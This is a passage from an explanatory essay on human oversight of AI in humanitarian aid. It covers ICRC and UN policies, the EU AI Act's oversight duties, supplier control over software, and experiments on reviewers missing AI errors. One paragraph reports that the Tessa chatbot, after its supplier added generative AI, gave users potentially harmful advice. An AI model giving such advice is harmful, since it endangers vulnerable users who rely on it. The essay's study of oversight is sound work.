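The burden might lead a manager to check a name again, or to go back to a donor and say that the money is not enough, in which case removing it harms the people at the bottom of the list. But it might also make the manager miserable without helping those people. Kapila offers no evidence either way, and it would be hard to collect. He also argues that, whatever the results, people in need are owed a decision by someone capable of being troubled by it.

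Nowak replies that selection without such software is no kinder. He cites a review of 42 poverty programmes in 25 countries, in which even the most accurate programme missed 44% of the people it was meant to reach. He also cites research showing that people tend to favour their own group, even when the groups are arbitrary. The review is weaker evidence than it seems, because many poverty programmes already select people with a formula. It shows that finding the poor is hard, whether people or formulas do the selecting.

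In Bangladesh, the community meetings missed 74 of every 100 eligible households, six more than the phone model. But Aiken and colleagues found no evidence that the meetings shut out ethnic minorities or socially isolated households. Residents were more likely than the phone model or the household survey to choose widows and widowers. The researchers counted it as an error to choose a widow who consumed slightly more than the cut-off, but her neighbours may have known that she was ill, or simply thought that she deserved help more. Results from one district aren't enough to settle whether people favour their own group when aid is scarce, and a public meeting of a dozen or more residents probably restrains favouritism better than one official with a list.

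An agency can rank people with software and still leave the burden of choosing with a person if a named manager sets the cut-off, signs it and answers to some of the families below it. That would meet part of Kapila's objection, because the cut-off usually excludes more people than the ranking does. In rural Togo, 71 of every 100 people who registered would have received nothing, whichever method was used to rank them.

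## Rules that require human control

Kapila argues on moral grounds that a person should bear the burden of choosing. Several organisations have written similar ideas into rules, but the rules differ in what they require people to do and who can enforce them. The ICRC has explained its position most fully, in a paper, a staff policy and public speeches.

### From a 2019 paper to a 2025 speech

The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) is mainly about warfare. It argues that humans must keep control of decisions that may seriously affect people's lives in armed conflict, and that AI should "augment human decision-makers, not replace them".

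Human control has a legal basis in war, because a commander must judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, and the laws of war hold people responsible for that judgement. No similar rule obliges an aid worker to decide personally which family gets a tent. The paper is correspondingly milder about humanitarian work, only listing human involvement in important decisions among the questions that AI raises.

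The ICRC also warned in 2019 that human control can fail even when a person is formally in charge. The person may not know what the system is doing, may have too little time to step in, or may trust it too much. People may also use the system as a "moral buffer", shifting responsibility for a hard decision onto it. One remedy the ICRC proposes is to design systems that inform decisions at "human speed".

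In 2024 the ICRC adopted a policy for its own use of AI. Balthasar Staehelin set out a broader principle in *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI* (2025), a speech he gave for the ICRC at a conference in Wuzhen, China. He said that any decision affecting someone's life, rights or dignity must stay under human control, however advanced AI becomes.

The 2019 paper covered decisions with serious consequences in armed conflict, while the speech sets no such threshold. Nearly every decision in aid affects somebody's life or dignity, so the principle, taken literally, would stop a warehouse program from reordering bandages by itself, because people could die if they ran out. But Staehelin was giving a speech, and the policy that guides ICRC staff is more measured.

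### What the ICRC's policy asks of staff

The policy, *Building a Responsible Humanitarian Approach*, also exists in Persian as *ایجاد رویکردی بشردوستانه و مسئولانه* (2025). It applies to all ICRC staff and to work with partners. An invented case shows what it requires. An ICRC office has 1,000 shelter kits for 3,000 displaced families and is considering software to rank the families by need.

1. Need. Staff start with the problem and compare AI with other solutions. They may use AI only if it is necessary and sufficient for a clear aim that they set beforehand. If an engineer could assess all 3,000 shelters in a week, the office might not need the software.
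2. Precaution. Staff grade the risk as high, medium or low. A ranking affects people's safety and dignity, so it needs extra analysis, and staff must test the software thoroughly before using it. They also assess the risks to personal data.
3. Explanation. The office tells families that software helps to rank them, why it does so and how the information about them affects the result.
4. Review. People check the software's data and results for as long as it is in use.
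5. Complaints and alternatives. Families can complain and seek a remedy. They can also opt out of the software without losing their chance of a kit, so the office needs another way to assess them.
6. Abstention. If the office can't adequately reduce a serious risk, it must reject the software or stop using it.

The requirements to start from a need and to abstain are the most valuable because they let staff refuse a system altogether, whereas human review only helps once somebody has decided to use one. In a November 2024 article, Pierrick Devidal, a policy adviser at the ICRC, writes that an organisation that can't explain when, why and how it uses AI should probably not use it.

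The policy requires human oversight but does not require a person to approve every result. It keeps responsibility for AI-supported decisions with the ICRC, the staff who use the system, or both. That wording could be unfair to staff, because a field worker who accepts a ranking did not choose the software and may have no way to inspect it. The manager who approved its use should carry more of the responsibility.

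The ICRC also wants AI to add to face-to-face contact and commits to taking special care not to weaken that contact. Staehelin explains that being close to people builds trust and helps the ICRC respond as their needs change. By this standard, the ICRC should send remote-driven trucks only where its staff cannot go.

The policy also bans some uses outright, and its list closely follows the one in the European Union's AI Act. Its ban on systems that rely on social scoring, described as evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, could reach further than the ICRC intended. Read literally, the ban covers the phone model in Togo, which estimated poverty partly from how many people someone contacted. The EU bans such scoring only if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated setting, a condition that the ICRC's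 text lacks.

The ICRC calls the policy's guidance aspirational and says that following it depends on money and staff. Several requirements apply only where possible. The ICRC's rules on personal data are stricter because they are binding and people can complain to its Data Protection Commission. A family would therefore have a clearer route to a remedy if the ICRC mishandled their photographs than if its software ranked them unfairly.

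The ICRC has also been trying to get the rest of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement to make similar commitments. In June 2026, the ICRC, the International Federation and eight national societies wrote a first draft resolution, *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies in humanitarian action* (2026).

### Is AI "just a tool"?

The ICRC's statements conflict on what it means to call AI a tool. The policy describes AI as a potential tool but says it is not in itself good, bad or neutral. Devidal lists the belief that technologies are "just tools" among the biases the ICRC had to overcome when it wrote the policy. He explains that people who believe this think everything depends on the user, so AI must be good if aid workers use it for good ends. The ICRC article *Artificial intelligence ethics and armed conflict* comes close to the view he rejects, arguing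 that AI is neither good nor bad until human thinking makes it so.

Pope Leo XIV agrees with Devidal in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which the Holy See (2026) quoted at the United Nations in June 2026. He argues that people must examine a system's design, and the view of people and society that its data and models contain, as well as asking whether they are using it for good or bad purposes. The Holy See's delegation added that every system embodies choices through "what it measures, ignores, and optimises".

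AllotNet counted households instead of people, which was a choice of this kind, and even an aid worker with the best intentions would have passed on the resulting bias against large families. The data also reflects people's choices. Haas (2025) points out in *How AI learns, and what it misses* that much of the data behind AI systems was not designed for humanitarian use.

The principle that AI is a tool and that people must answer for its results does not depend on software being neutral. If the software's design contains choices about values, supervising how staff use it is not enough. Somebody must also check its goal, its data and its limits before anyone relies on it.

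Devidal's objection therefore strengthens the principle but also makes it harder to follow. The people who made the choices may work for a company on another continent, and the aid worker who is responsible for the result may never learn what those choices were.

The idea that technology is never neutral is also too broad to help an agency decide which systems to check. A program that finds the shortest road and one that ranks hungry families both contain choices, but a bad choice in the first may only waste fuel. An agency with little time should concentrate on systems in which a hidden choice could deprive someone of aid, especially if staff can't change it. WFP's planners can add a limit to Optimus and run it again within the same week, but an official in Togo could not have changed how the system there estimated a farmer's poverty from a pattern of phone calls.

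### What binds the UN, WFP and everyone else

In 2022, the heads of UN organisations endorsed principles for the ethical use of AI, which require that people be able to oversee and overrule AI systems. As a rule, UN organisations must not let AI make life-and-death decisions or other decisions that affect fundamental rights. This goes further than the ICRC's policy. However, each organisation has to turn the principles into its own rules, and no outside court or regulator enforces the principles.

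WFP's internal rules can be easier to enforce than the UN principles because the agency employs the people who run its systems. It can tell staff in Mali to check every suspected duplicate record, audit whether they do so and discipline anyone who doesn't. But it can also change its rules without asking the people they protect, and a family that loses its rations has to complain to the same agency that stopped them.

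Breaking the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to judge who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

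- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary skill, training and authority. This is more specific than anything in the ICRC's policy. But Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. A benefits office might comply by letting software grant simple claims while an official watches the results and can stop the software, an arrangement known as having a human on the loop. Separate EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

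The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

Whether an aid organisation falls under point 5(a) depends on where it is based, where people use the system's results and whether it acts for a public authority. These invented cases show the difference:

| Who uses AI to choose recipients | Does point 5(a) apply? |
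|---|---|
| A Greek charity that allocates housing aid for a city council | Yes, because it acts for a public authority in the EU |
| A Berlin charity that gives private donations to families in Mali | Probably not. The Act can cover the charity, but it is not acting for a public authority |
| A Kenyan charity that works only in Kenya | No, because neither the charity nor the use of the results is in the EU |
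| A UN agency that allocates aid to refugees for a Polish ministry | Possibly, but authorities could not enforce it against the agency |

It is less clear whether point 5(a) covers a charity that spends a European government's money abroad. A lawyer could argue that the charity acts on the government's behalf, but point 5(a) appears to have been written for domestic welfare systems. Togo's Novissi programme would fall outside the Act because the Togolese government ran it for people in Togo. The strictest of these rules therefore gives little protection to most people who depend on humanitarian aid.

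UN immunity means that an Italian regulator could not fine WFP, which has its headquarters in Rome, or force it to switch off a system. A 1946 convention protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it gives up that protection in a particular case. The Act's own text does not clearly exclude WFP, because it exempts international organisations only for certain kinds of police and judicial cooperation. The ICRC is not part of the UN, but agreements with many governments give it similar protection.

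This immunity exists for a good reason, since without it a government at war could use its courts to demand lists of the people an agency feeds. But it also prevents those people from suing the agency. The convention requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes, but leaves the UN to design the remedy for its own mistakes.

Immunity does not cover the UN's suppliers. A company that sells a high-risk system in the EU must build in the controls that Article 14 requires, and a UN agency that buys the same product should get them too.

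### When the supplier controls the system

Rules on human control are of little use if an agency does not know what its software is doing. Giulio Coppi (2026) examines this problem in *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, written for the digital rights group Access Now. Drawing on 70 interviews, he identifies eight ways in which algorithmic tools enter aid organisations. Normal purchasing procedures fully cover only two, buying and licensing, and partly cover tools that an organisation develops itself or with a partner.

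The remaining four largely bypass these procedures. Staff use chatbots on work devices without approval or on their own phones, and suppliers add features through major and minor updates. None of the organisations Coppi consulted had an official purchasing procedure for algorithmic systems. Experts told him that aid groups and companies often trust each other to check for possible harm, so nobody is responsible for making sure it happens.

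The clearest example of a harmful update comes from outside humanitarian aid. The US National Eating Disorder Association used a chatbot called Tessa, which gave answers researchers had written in advance. Its supplier, Cass, then added generative AI, which composes new answers, and Tessa began giving users potentially harmful advice. The association took the chatbot down. Cass says the contract allowed the upgrade, while the association says nobody told it about the change and it would not have agreed. Coppi traces Tessa to Karim, a prototype for displaced young people in Lebanon.

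The association ended up running a different system from the one it had approved. If an aid agency tests a ranking program for months, trains its reviewers and explains the method to families, a single update could make all that work out of date.

Coppi's best-known example of a disputed supplier is Palantir, an American data company that is one of WFP's partners on Optimus and also works for armed forces and intelligence agencies. In 2019 WFP and Palantir announced a five-year partnership worth $45 million, and critics objected on ethical and human rights grounds. According to Coppi, WFP and Palantir dismissed the criticism and pointed to privacy safeguards. WFP said at the time that it would keep control of its data and that Palantir could not use them for its own profit.

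That reply addresses the fear that Palantir would misuse the data, and Coppi presents no evidence that the company did. But it doesn't show that WFP could easily do without Palantir. Suppose an agency has spent five years building its planning around one company's software, and replacing it would take a year and $10 million. The company could raise its price or change how the software works, and the agency would have little choice but to accept. The agency's managers could still overrule any delivery plan, but they would have lost much of their control over the system that produces the plans. Devidal therefore lists this kind of dependence among the drawbacks that agencies should weigh against any savings from AI.

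An armed group may distrust an aid agency that shares a supplier with the group's enemy. The ICRC's policy rules out AI suppliers that are directly involved in armed conflict or closely tied to a warring party's military activities. Palantir would almost certainly be excluded, but the policy does not bind WFP.

The ICRC may find its own rule hard to follow, because applying it strictly would leave few large commercial suppliers to choose from. Coppi reports that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all signed contracts with the US Defense Department. Microsoft, a leading supplier to aid organisations, cut off some services to the Israeli military in 2025 after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. A supplier can also take on military work after an agency has chosen it. OpenAI announced a partnership with the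 International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, in May 2024 and had a $200 million defence contract little more than a year later.

Coppi concludes that aid organisations reduce the risk most by developing their own systems from open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and adapt. He admits that most can't afford this. Vinck and Pham add that open source is not automatically trustworthy, and an agency without engineers may be no better at finding faults in open code than in a closed product. But an agency that runs its own copy of an open model can keep that version for as long as it likes, so no supplier can change it overnight as Cass changed Tessa.

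Agencies that depend on commercial software can negotiate contracts that require notice of every significant change and let them keep the old version while staff test the new one. They can also keep a set of past cases and run them again after each update. If an update changes 1% of decisions, a set of 200 typical cases has an 87% chance of revealing at least one change. If it changes only one decision in 1,000, the chance falls to 18%, and the agency would need about 3,000 cases to raise it to 95%. Since suppliers may not announce every update, staff should also run the test on a fixed schedule.

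## Whether human review catches errors

The right to reverse a system's output helps only if people notice when the output is wrong. Many of the safeguards described so far depend on people noticing errors. WFP staff in Mali check every suspected duplicate record, Nowak wants people to review a queue of households, and the EU requires human oversight of software that decides on public benefits. Researchers have tested how well people catch such errors, though mostly in hiring, medicine and the courts.

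### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight that the policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them.

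For example, an agency might want to buy software that ranks families by need, although tests show that it often places disabled people too low. Critics object, and the agency replies that a caseworker will approve every decision. This may satisfy the critics, but it doesn't improve the ranking, and if caseworkers rarely spot the mistakes, the same families lose out. When a journalist finds such a case, the agency can blame the caseworker, and the supplier can say its product only gives advice.

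Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Aid agencies could adopt the first step fairly easily, since the ICRC already asks its staff to show that they need AI before using it. The second step is harder because refugees don't elect the people who run aid agencies. An agency could ask camp representatives for approval, but the representatives might not feel free to refuse an organisation that feeds them.

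Green's argument depends on his claim that people are bad at oversight. If reviewers caught most errors, the promise of human review would be a good reason to accept an imperfect system.

### How people respond to wrong advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money.

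Some professionals chose alone. Others got advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic counted.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people could still override it to suit their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

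The professionals weren't necessarily careless, since they earned more when their chosen applicant did well, and the discriminatory AI was somewhat more accurate in the researchers' own tests. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. An aid worker whose manager wants to cut the list by Friday is in a similar position.

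Reviewers can also accept more errors when correcting them takes extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong were more likely to accept wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

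An agency can easily create the same problem by accident. If a reviewer can confirm a duplicate with one click but must fill in a form to clear a family, some families will lose their rations because reviewers avoid the form.

People also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' training may have protected them from trusting the AI too much, but it did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

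AI advice can lead experts to correct their mistakes or to make new ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice moved their estimates across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments. But that total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, it misled the specialists more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

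Judges, too, often depart from an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, describes a study in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. Some judges did better than the algorithm. In another study, however, a defendant's race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice. The evidence from courts is weak overall, but it suggests counting overrides is a poor way to measure human control, because an override can correct an error or add one.

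These results only partly support Green. People don't approve everything a machine suggests, but they often can't tell which suggestions are wrong. How often they fail depends heavily on the task, so none of these percentages would apply directly to a food register.

### Crisis analysts who noticed a problem and left it

The experiment closest to aid work did not involve AI. In *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022) invited 24 people to The Hague in January 2020. Twenty-one had experience as crisis analysts or decision-makers, including staff from the Red Cross, World Vision and MapAction, and three were students. Three groups each handled one invented country in an epidemic modelled on the 2014 to 2016 Ebola outbreak.

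The researchers had hidden two faults in the data. First, they split the case numbers for each country's worst-hit district between the analysts, so each analyst's file showed only one month of that district's cases. In one country, this district had 310 cases over four months, but the individual files showed 5, 20, 125 or 160. Even the highest of these was lower than the totals for three other districts. Second, only one analyst in each group had figures for hospital beds. Analysts could correct both faults by combining their files.

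The analysts had two and a half hours to prepare maps and tables. Decision-makers then joined them and had an hour to place a limited number of treatment centres.

All three groups noticed that their case numbers differed but missed the problem with the beds, and none corrected either fault. In some cases one analyst put an incomplete file in a shared folder and everyone else worked from it. One group warned the other two about the problem, but all three still presented results based on incomplete data.

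The decision-makers asked whether they could trust the numbers, and the analysts admitted that their files differed. But the discussion soon returned to where the centres should go, with one decision-maker saying that "indecision kills."

Finally, the participants read one-line summaries of ten new datasets and could choose which to request. Five summaries supported their choice of priority district and five contradicted it. The 17 people in the analysis requested an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones, even though they knew their original data had problems.

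Experienced people can therefore notice an error and still fail to correct it, even when the missing information is available in the same room. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and a wish for harmony within the groups. That is plausible, but they did not test a comparison group with more time, and three groups are a very small sample.

None of these experiments tested aid workers reviewing AI output, so an agency that relies on such reviews is mostly assuming its staff will do better than bankers, pathologists and judges. They may, particularly if they know the families concerned. The agency could test this before it starts using the software by giving its reviewers some cases with known errors.

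### Volunteers and chatbots in Sudan

There is some evidence on how aid workers say they check AI. Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, studied Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network of more than 26,000 volunteers who provide food, medical help and shelter. The researchers surveyed 89 volunteers and interviewed 15, nine of whom used AI in this work.

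In the survey, 49 people said they used chatbots or similar tools for work, usually on their own phones. Of these, 22 used them to translate, 21 to analyse data and 20 to write social media posts.

Some volunteers turned to AI because the war had cut them off from experts. One was inspecting the solar panels at a dialysis centre alone, without a measuring tape, and did not expect to be able to return. He asked Google's Gemini to judge from photographs whether shadows would fall on the panels. He then took the answer to the engineer in charge, who had already allowed for the problem. Another volunteer asked chatbots for activities to help children who were terrified by gunfire.

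Several volunteers have firm rules about what not to share with a chatbot. One would never upload lists of people receiving aid, account numbers or payments to volunteers. Another has the chatbot write a project's overview and objectives, then adds the names and budget by hand. A health coordinator uses AI to organise her work but not to decide what a community needs. "AI does not know the actual situation," she said, so she asks volunteers in the area.

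People don't always follow their own rules. Three other volunteers said they kept sensitive data out of chatbots, but then described work that seemed to involve uploading names, numbers or original records. It is unclear from the interviews whether they removed the identifying details first.

Volunteers check answers by comparing them with what they already know and passing them to colleagues with the right expertise or local knowledge. Sometimes the user checks the result, and sometimes the whole team or a designated person does. A volunteer who handles money checks even fractions, because small errors matter. Project costs also need current local information, since prices and exchange rates can change within a week.

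Not everyone sees the need for human review. In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that they usually had to verify AI output, but 21% disagreed that urgent situations required human review, and 29% disagreed that inaccurate answers could harm the people they help.

Ali and colleagues conclude that war makes chatbots most useful where their answers are hardest to check. One volunteer gave the example of a girl having a seizure when no doctor can come and taking her to one would risk her life. The volunteer asks a chatbot because the danger puts doctors out of reach, so no one qualified can check its answer.

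Ali and colleagues advise against basing a serious decision only on unverified output, which is sensible when there is an alternative. But the volunteer in this example has no doctor to consult and would otherwise have to rely on her own knowledge, so a rule that bans unchecked medical advice could leave the girl worse off.

The study can't show how well the volunteers' checks work. All but one of those invited to share their screens declined, for security and privacy reasons, so the researchers had to rely on what people told them. The sample also left out many volunteers in the most dangerous areas, where people can be arrested just for having a phone.

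Even so, these volunteers have an advantage over many office reviewers, because they can often check a chatbot's answer against information the chatbot doesn't have, such as today's price of lentils in the local market.

### A thousand cases and too few minutes

An invented example shows how a review can become a formality. Software flags 1,000 families as having registered twice, and 100 of the flags are wrong. A reviewer must confirm each flag before the family loses its second ration or, if the flag is wrong, its only one.

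In 15 minutes, a reviewer can compare the photographs, phone the family and ask the other registration site for its records. In five minutes, the reviewer can compare the photographs and make one call. One minute is only enough to look at the photographs, and 15 seconds is barely enough for that. The shares of errors caught are assumptions.

| Time per case | Total staff time | Wrong flags caught | Families who wrongly lose food |
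|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 90 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 60 | 40 |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 20 | 80 |
| 15 seconds | 4 hours | 5 | 95 |

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. *Green* (Hindi, 2025), an article from Green's university, quotes him as saying that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

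A review is a formality when the results would be almost the same without it. In the last row, 95 of the 100 mistakes go through, yet the agency can truthfully report that a person approved every removal.

The approval rate wouldn't reveal the problem. The 15-second reviewer confirms 995 of the 1,000 flags, or 99.5%, but a perfect reviewer would confirm the same share if the software had made only five mistakes. To tell the two apart, a manager could secretly add 20 cases known to be wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors should find about 18 of them, compared with about one for a reviewer who catches 5%.

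More accurate software can make the reviewer's job harder. If only one flag in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer may confirm hundreds in a row and stop looking closely. The better software is still preferable because the total harm is much smaller, but an agency can't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors when errors become rarer.

If an agency has only 20 hours of staff time for 1,000 cases, reviewers would do better to check 80 chosen at random, spending 15 minutes on each, than to rush through them all. They would expect about eight of the 80 flags to be wrong and would catch about seven. A hurried check of every case would catch over 20 errors, but the manager would learn from the careful sample that roughly one flag in ten is wrong, which is reason enough to fix the software.

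The other 920 families would keep their rations until someone could check their cases properly. About 830 of them did register twice, so this would waste food that other people need. The agency should decide openly whether that waste is worse than cutting off the other 90 or so families by mistake, and not leave the choice to a reviewer who has 15 seconds to decide.

### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for deciding whether oversight can work. It grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. Under this framework, oversight works if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a reviewer is not enough.

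Their framework separates monitoring from intervention. To monitor a system, people need the right information, and they must be able to spot the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the skill, permission and willingness to act, as well as a remedy that is practical in the time available. For aid agencies, this comes down to five conditions:

1. Knowledge. Reviewers must know what the system measures and where it tends to fail. Someone who doesn't know that a program counts households instead of people won't look for large families near the bottom of its list.
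2. Time. The agency should measure how long a proper check takes and then limit the number of cases or hire more reviewers. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.
3. Authority to refuse. A reviewer must be able to stop a decision without asking the manager who wants it approved. This includes being free from punishment for the delay.
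4. Independent information. Reviewers need something the software did not use, such as a phone call, a home visit or a neighbour's account. If they see only the score and the data behind it, any mistake in the data will mislead them too.
5. A record of overrides. Reviewers should write down what they changed and why, and someone should later find out whether they were right. The record can reveal a fault in the software, or a reviewer who keeps rejecting people from one ethnic group.

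If one condition isn't met, meeting the others can be useless. Paulus's analysts had the skills and the missing data, and nobody stopped them from combining their files, but they believed they had no time to do so.

The record of overrides matters because some faults show up only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore want several levels of oversight. One person checks individual results, another looks for patterns across many results and can have the system changed, and a third makes sure the organisation follows the rules. A small charity may need one person to do all three jobs, but that person should still set aside time to look for patterns.

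Adding reviewers does not always help. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they saw a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The same could happen with a food list that needs two signatures.

So far, the researchers have used the framework to describe oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They have not shown that organisations using it make fewer mistakes. For now, it is useful because it can show when oversight won't work. In Togo, for example, having officials approve each result would have added little because they had no independent way to check the phone model's estimates.

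### Someone to answer for the decision

Even a reviewer who misses most errors may be worth having, because somebody then has to answer for the result. A family that loses its food can ask for the person who approved the decision, and the agency can't blame the computer. The Sudanese volunteer who handles money agrees. If someone uses an AI's output without checking it, he said, "We cannot leave it at 'It was the AI's fault.'"

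Accountability may also make people more careful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the screen.

This defence works only if the person who answers for a decision had some control over it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that what a system did can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. The 15-second reviewer does not meet this condition. Blaming that reviewer for the 95 wrongful removals would make them a scapegoat for errors they had no fair chance to prevent.

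Reviewers should answer only for mistakes they had the time and information to catch. The manager who gave them only four hours to review 1,000 cases should answer for the mistakes they missed as a result, at least if that manager knew how often the software was wrong.

Green's objection still applies if an agency uses the reviewer as an excuse to buy worse software or close its complaints desk. Otherwise, even a weak review does some good. In the example, a review of 15 seconds per case spares five families.

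The other 95 families know at once that the software was wrong about them. If they all complained and each case took 15 minutes to correct, staff would need about 24 hours, compared with 250 hours to check every flag properly. But some would have no phone or would not know whom to call, and all would go without food while they waited.
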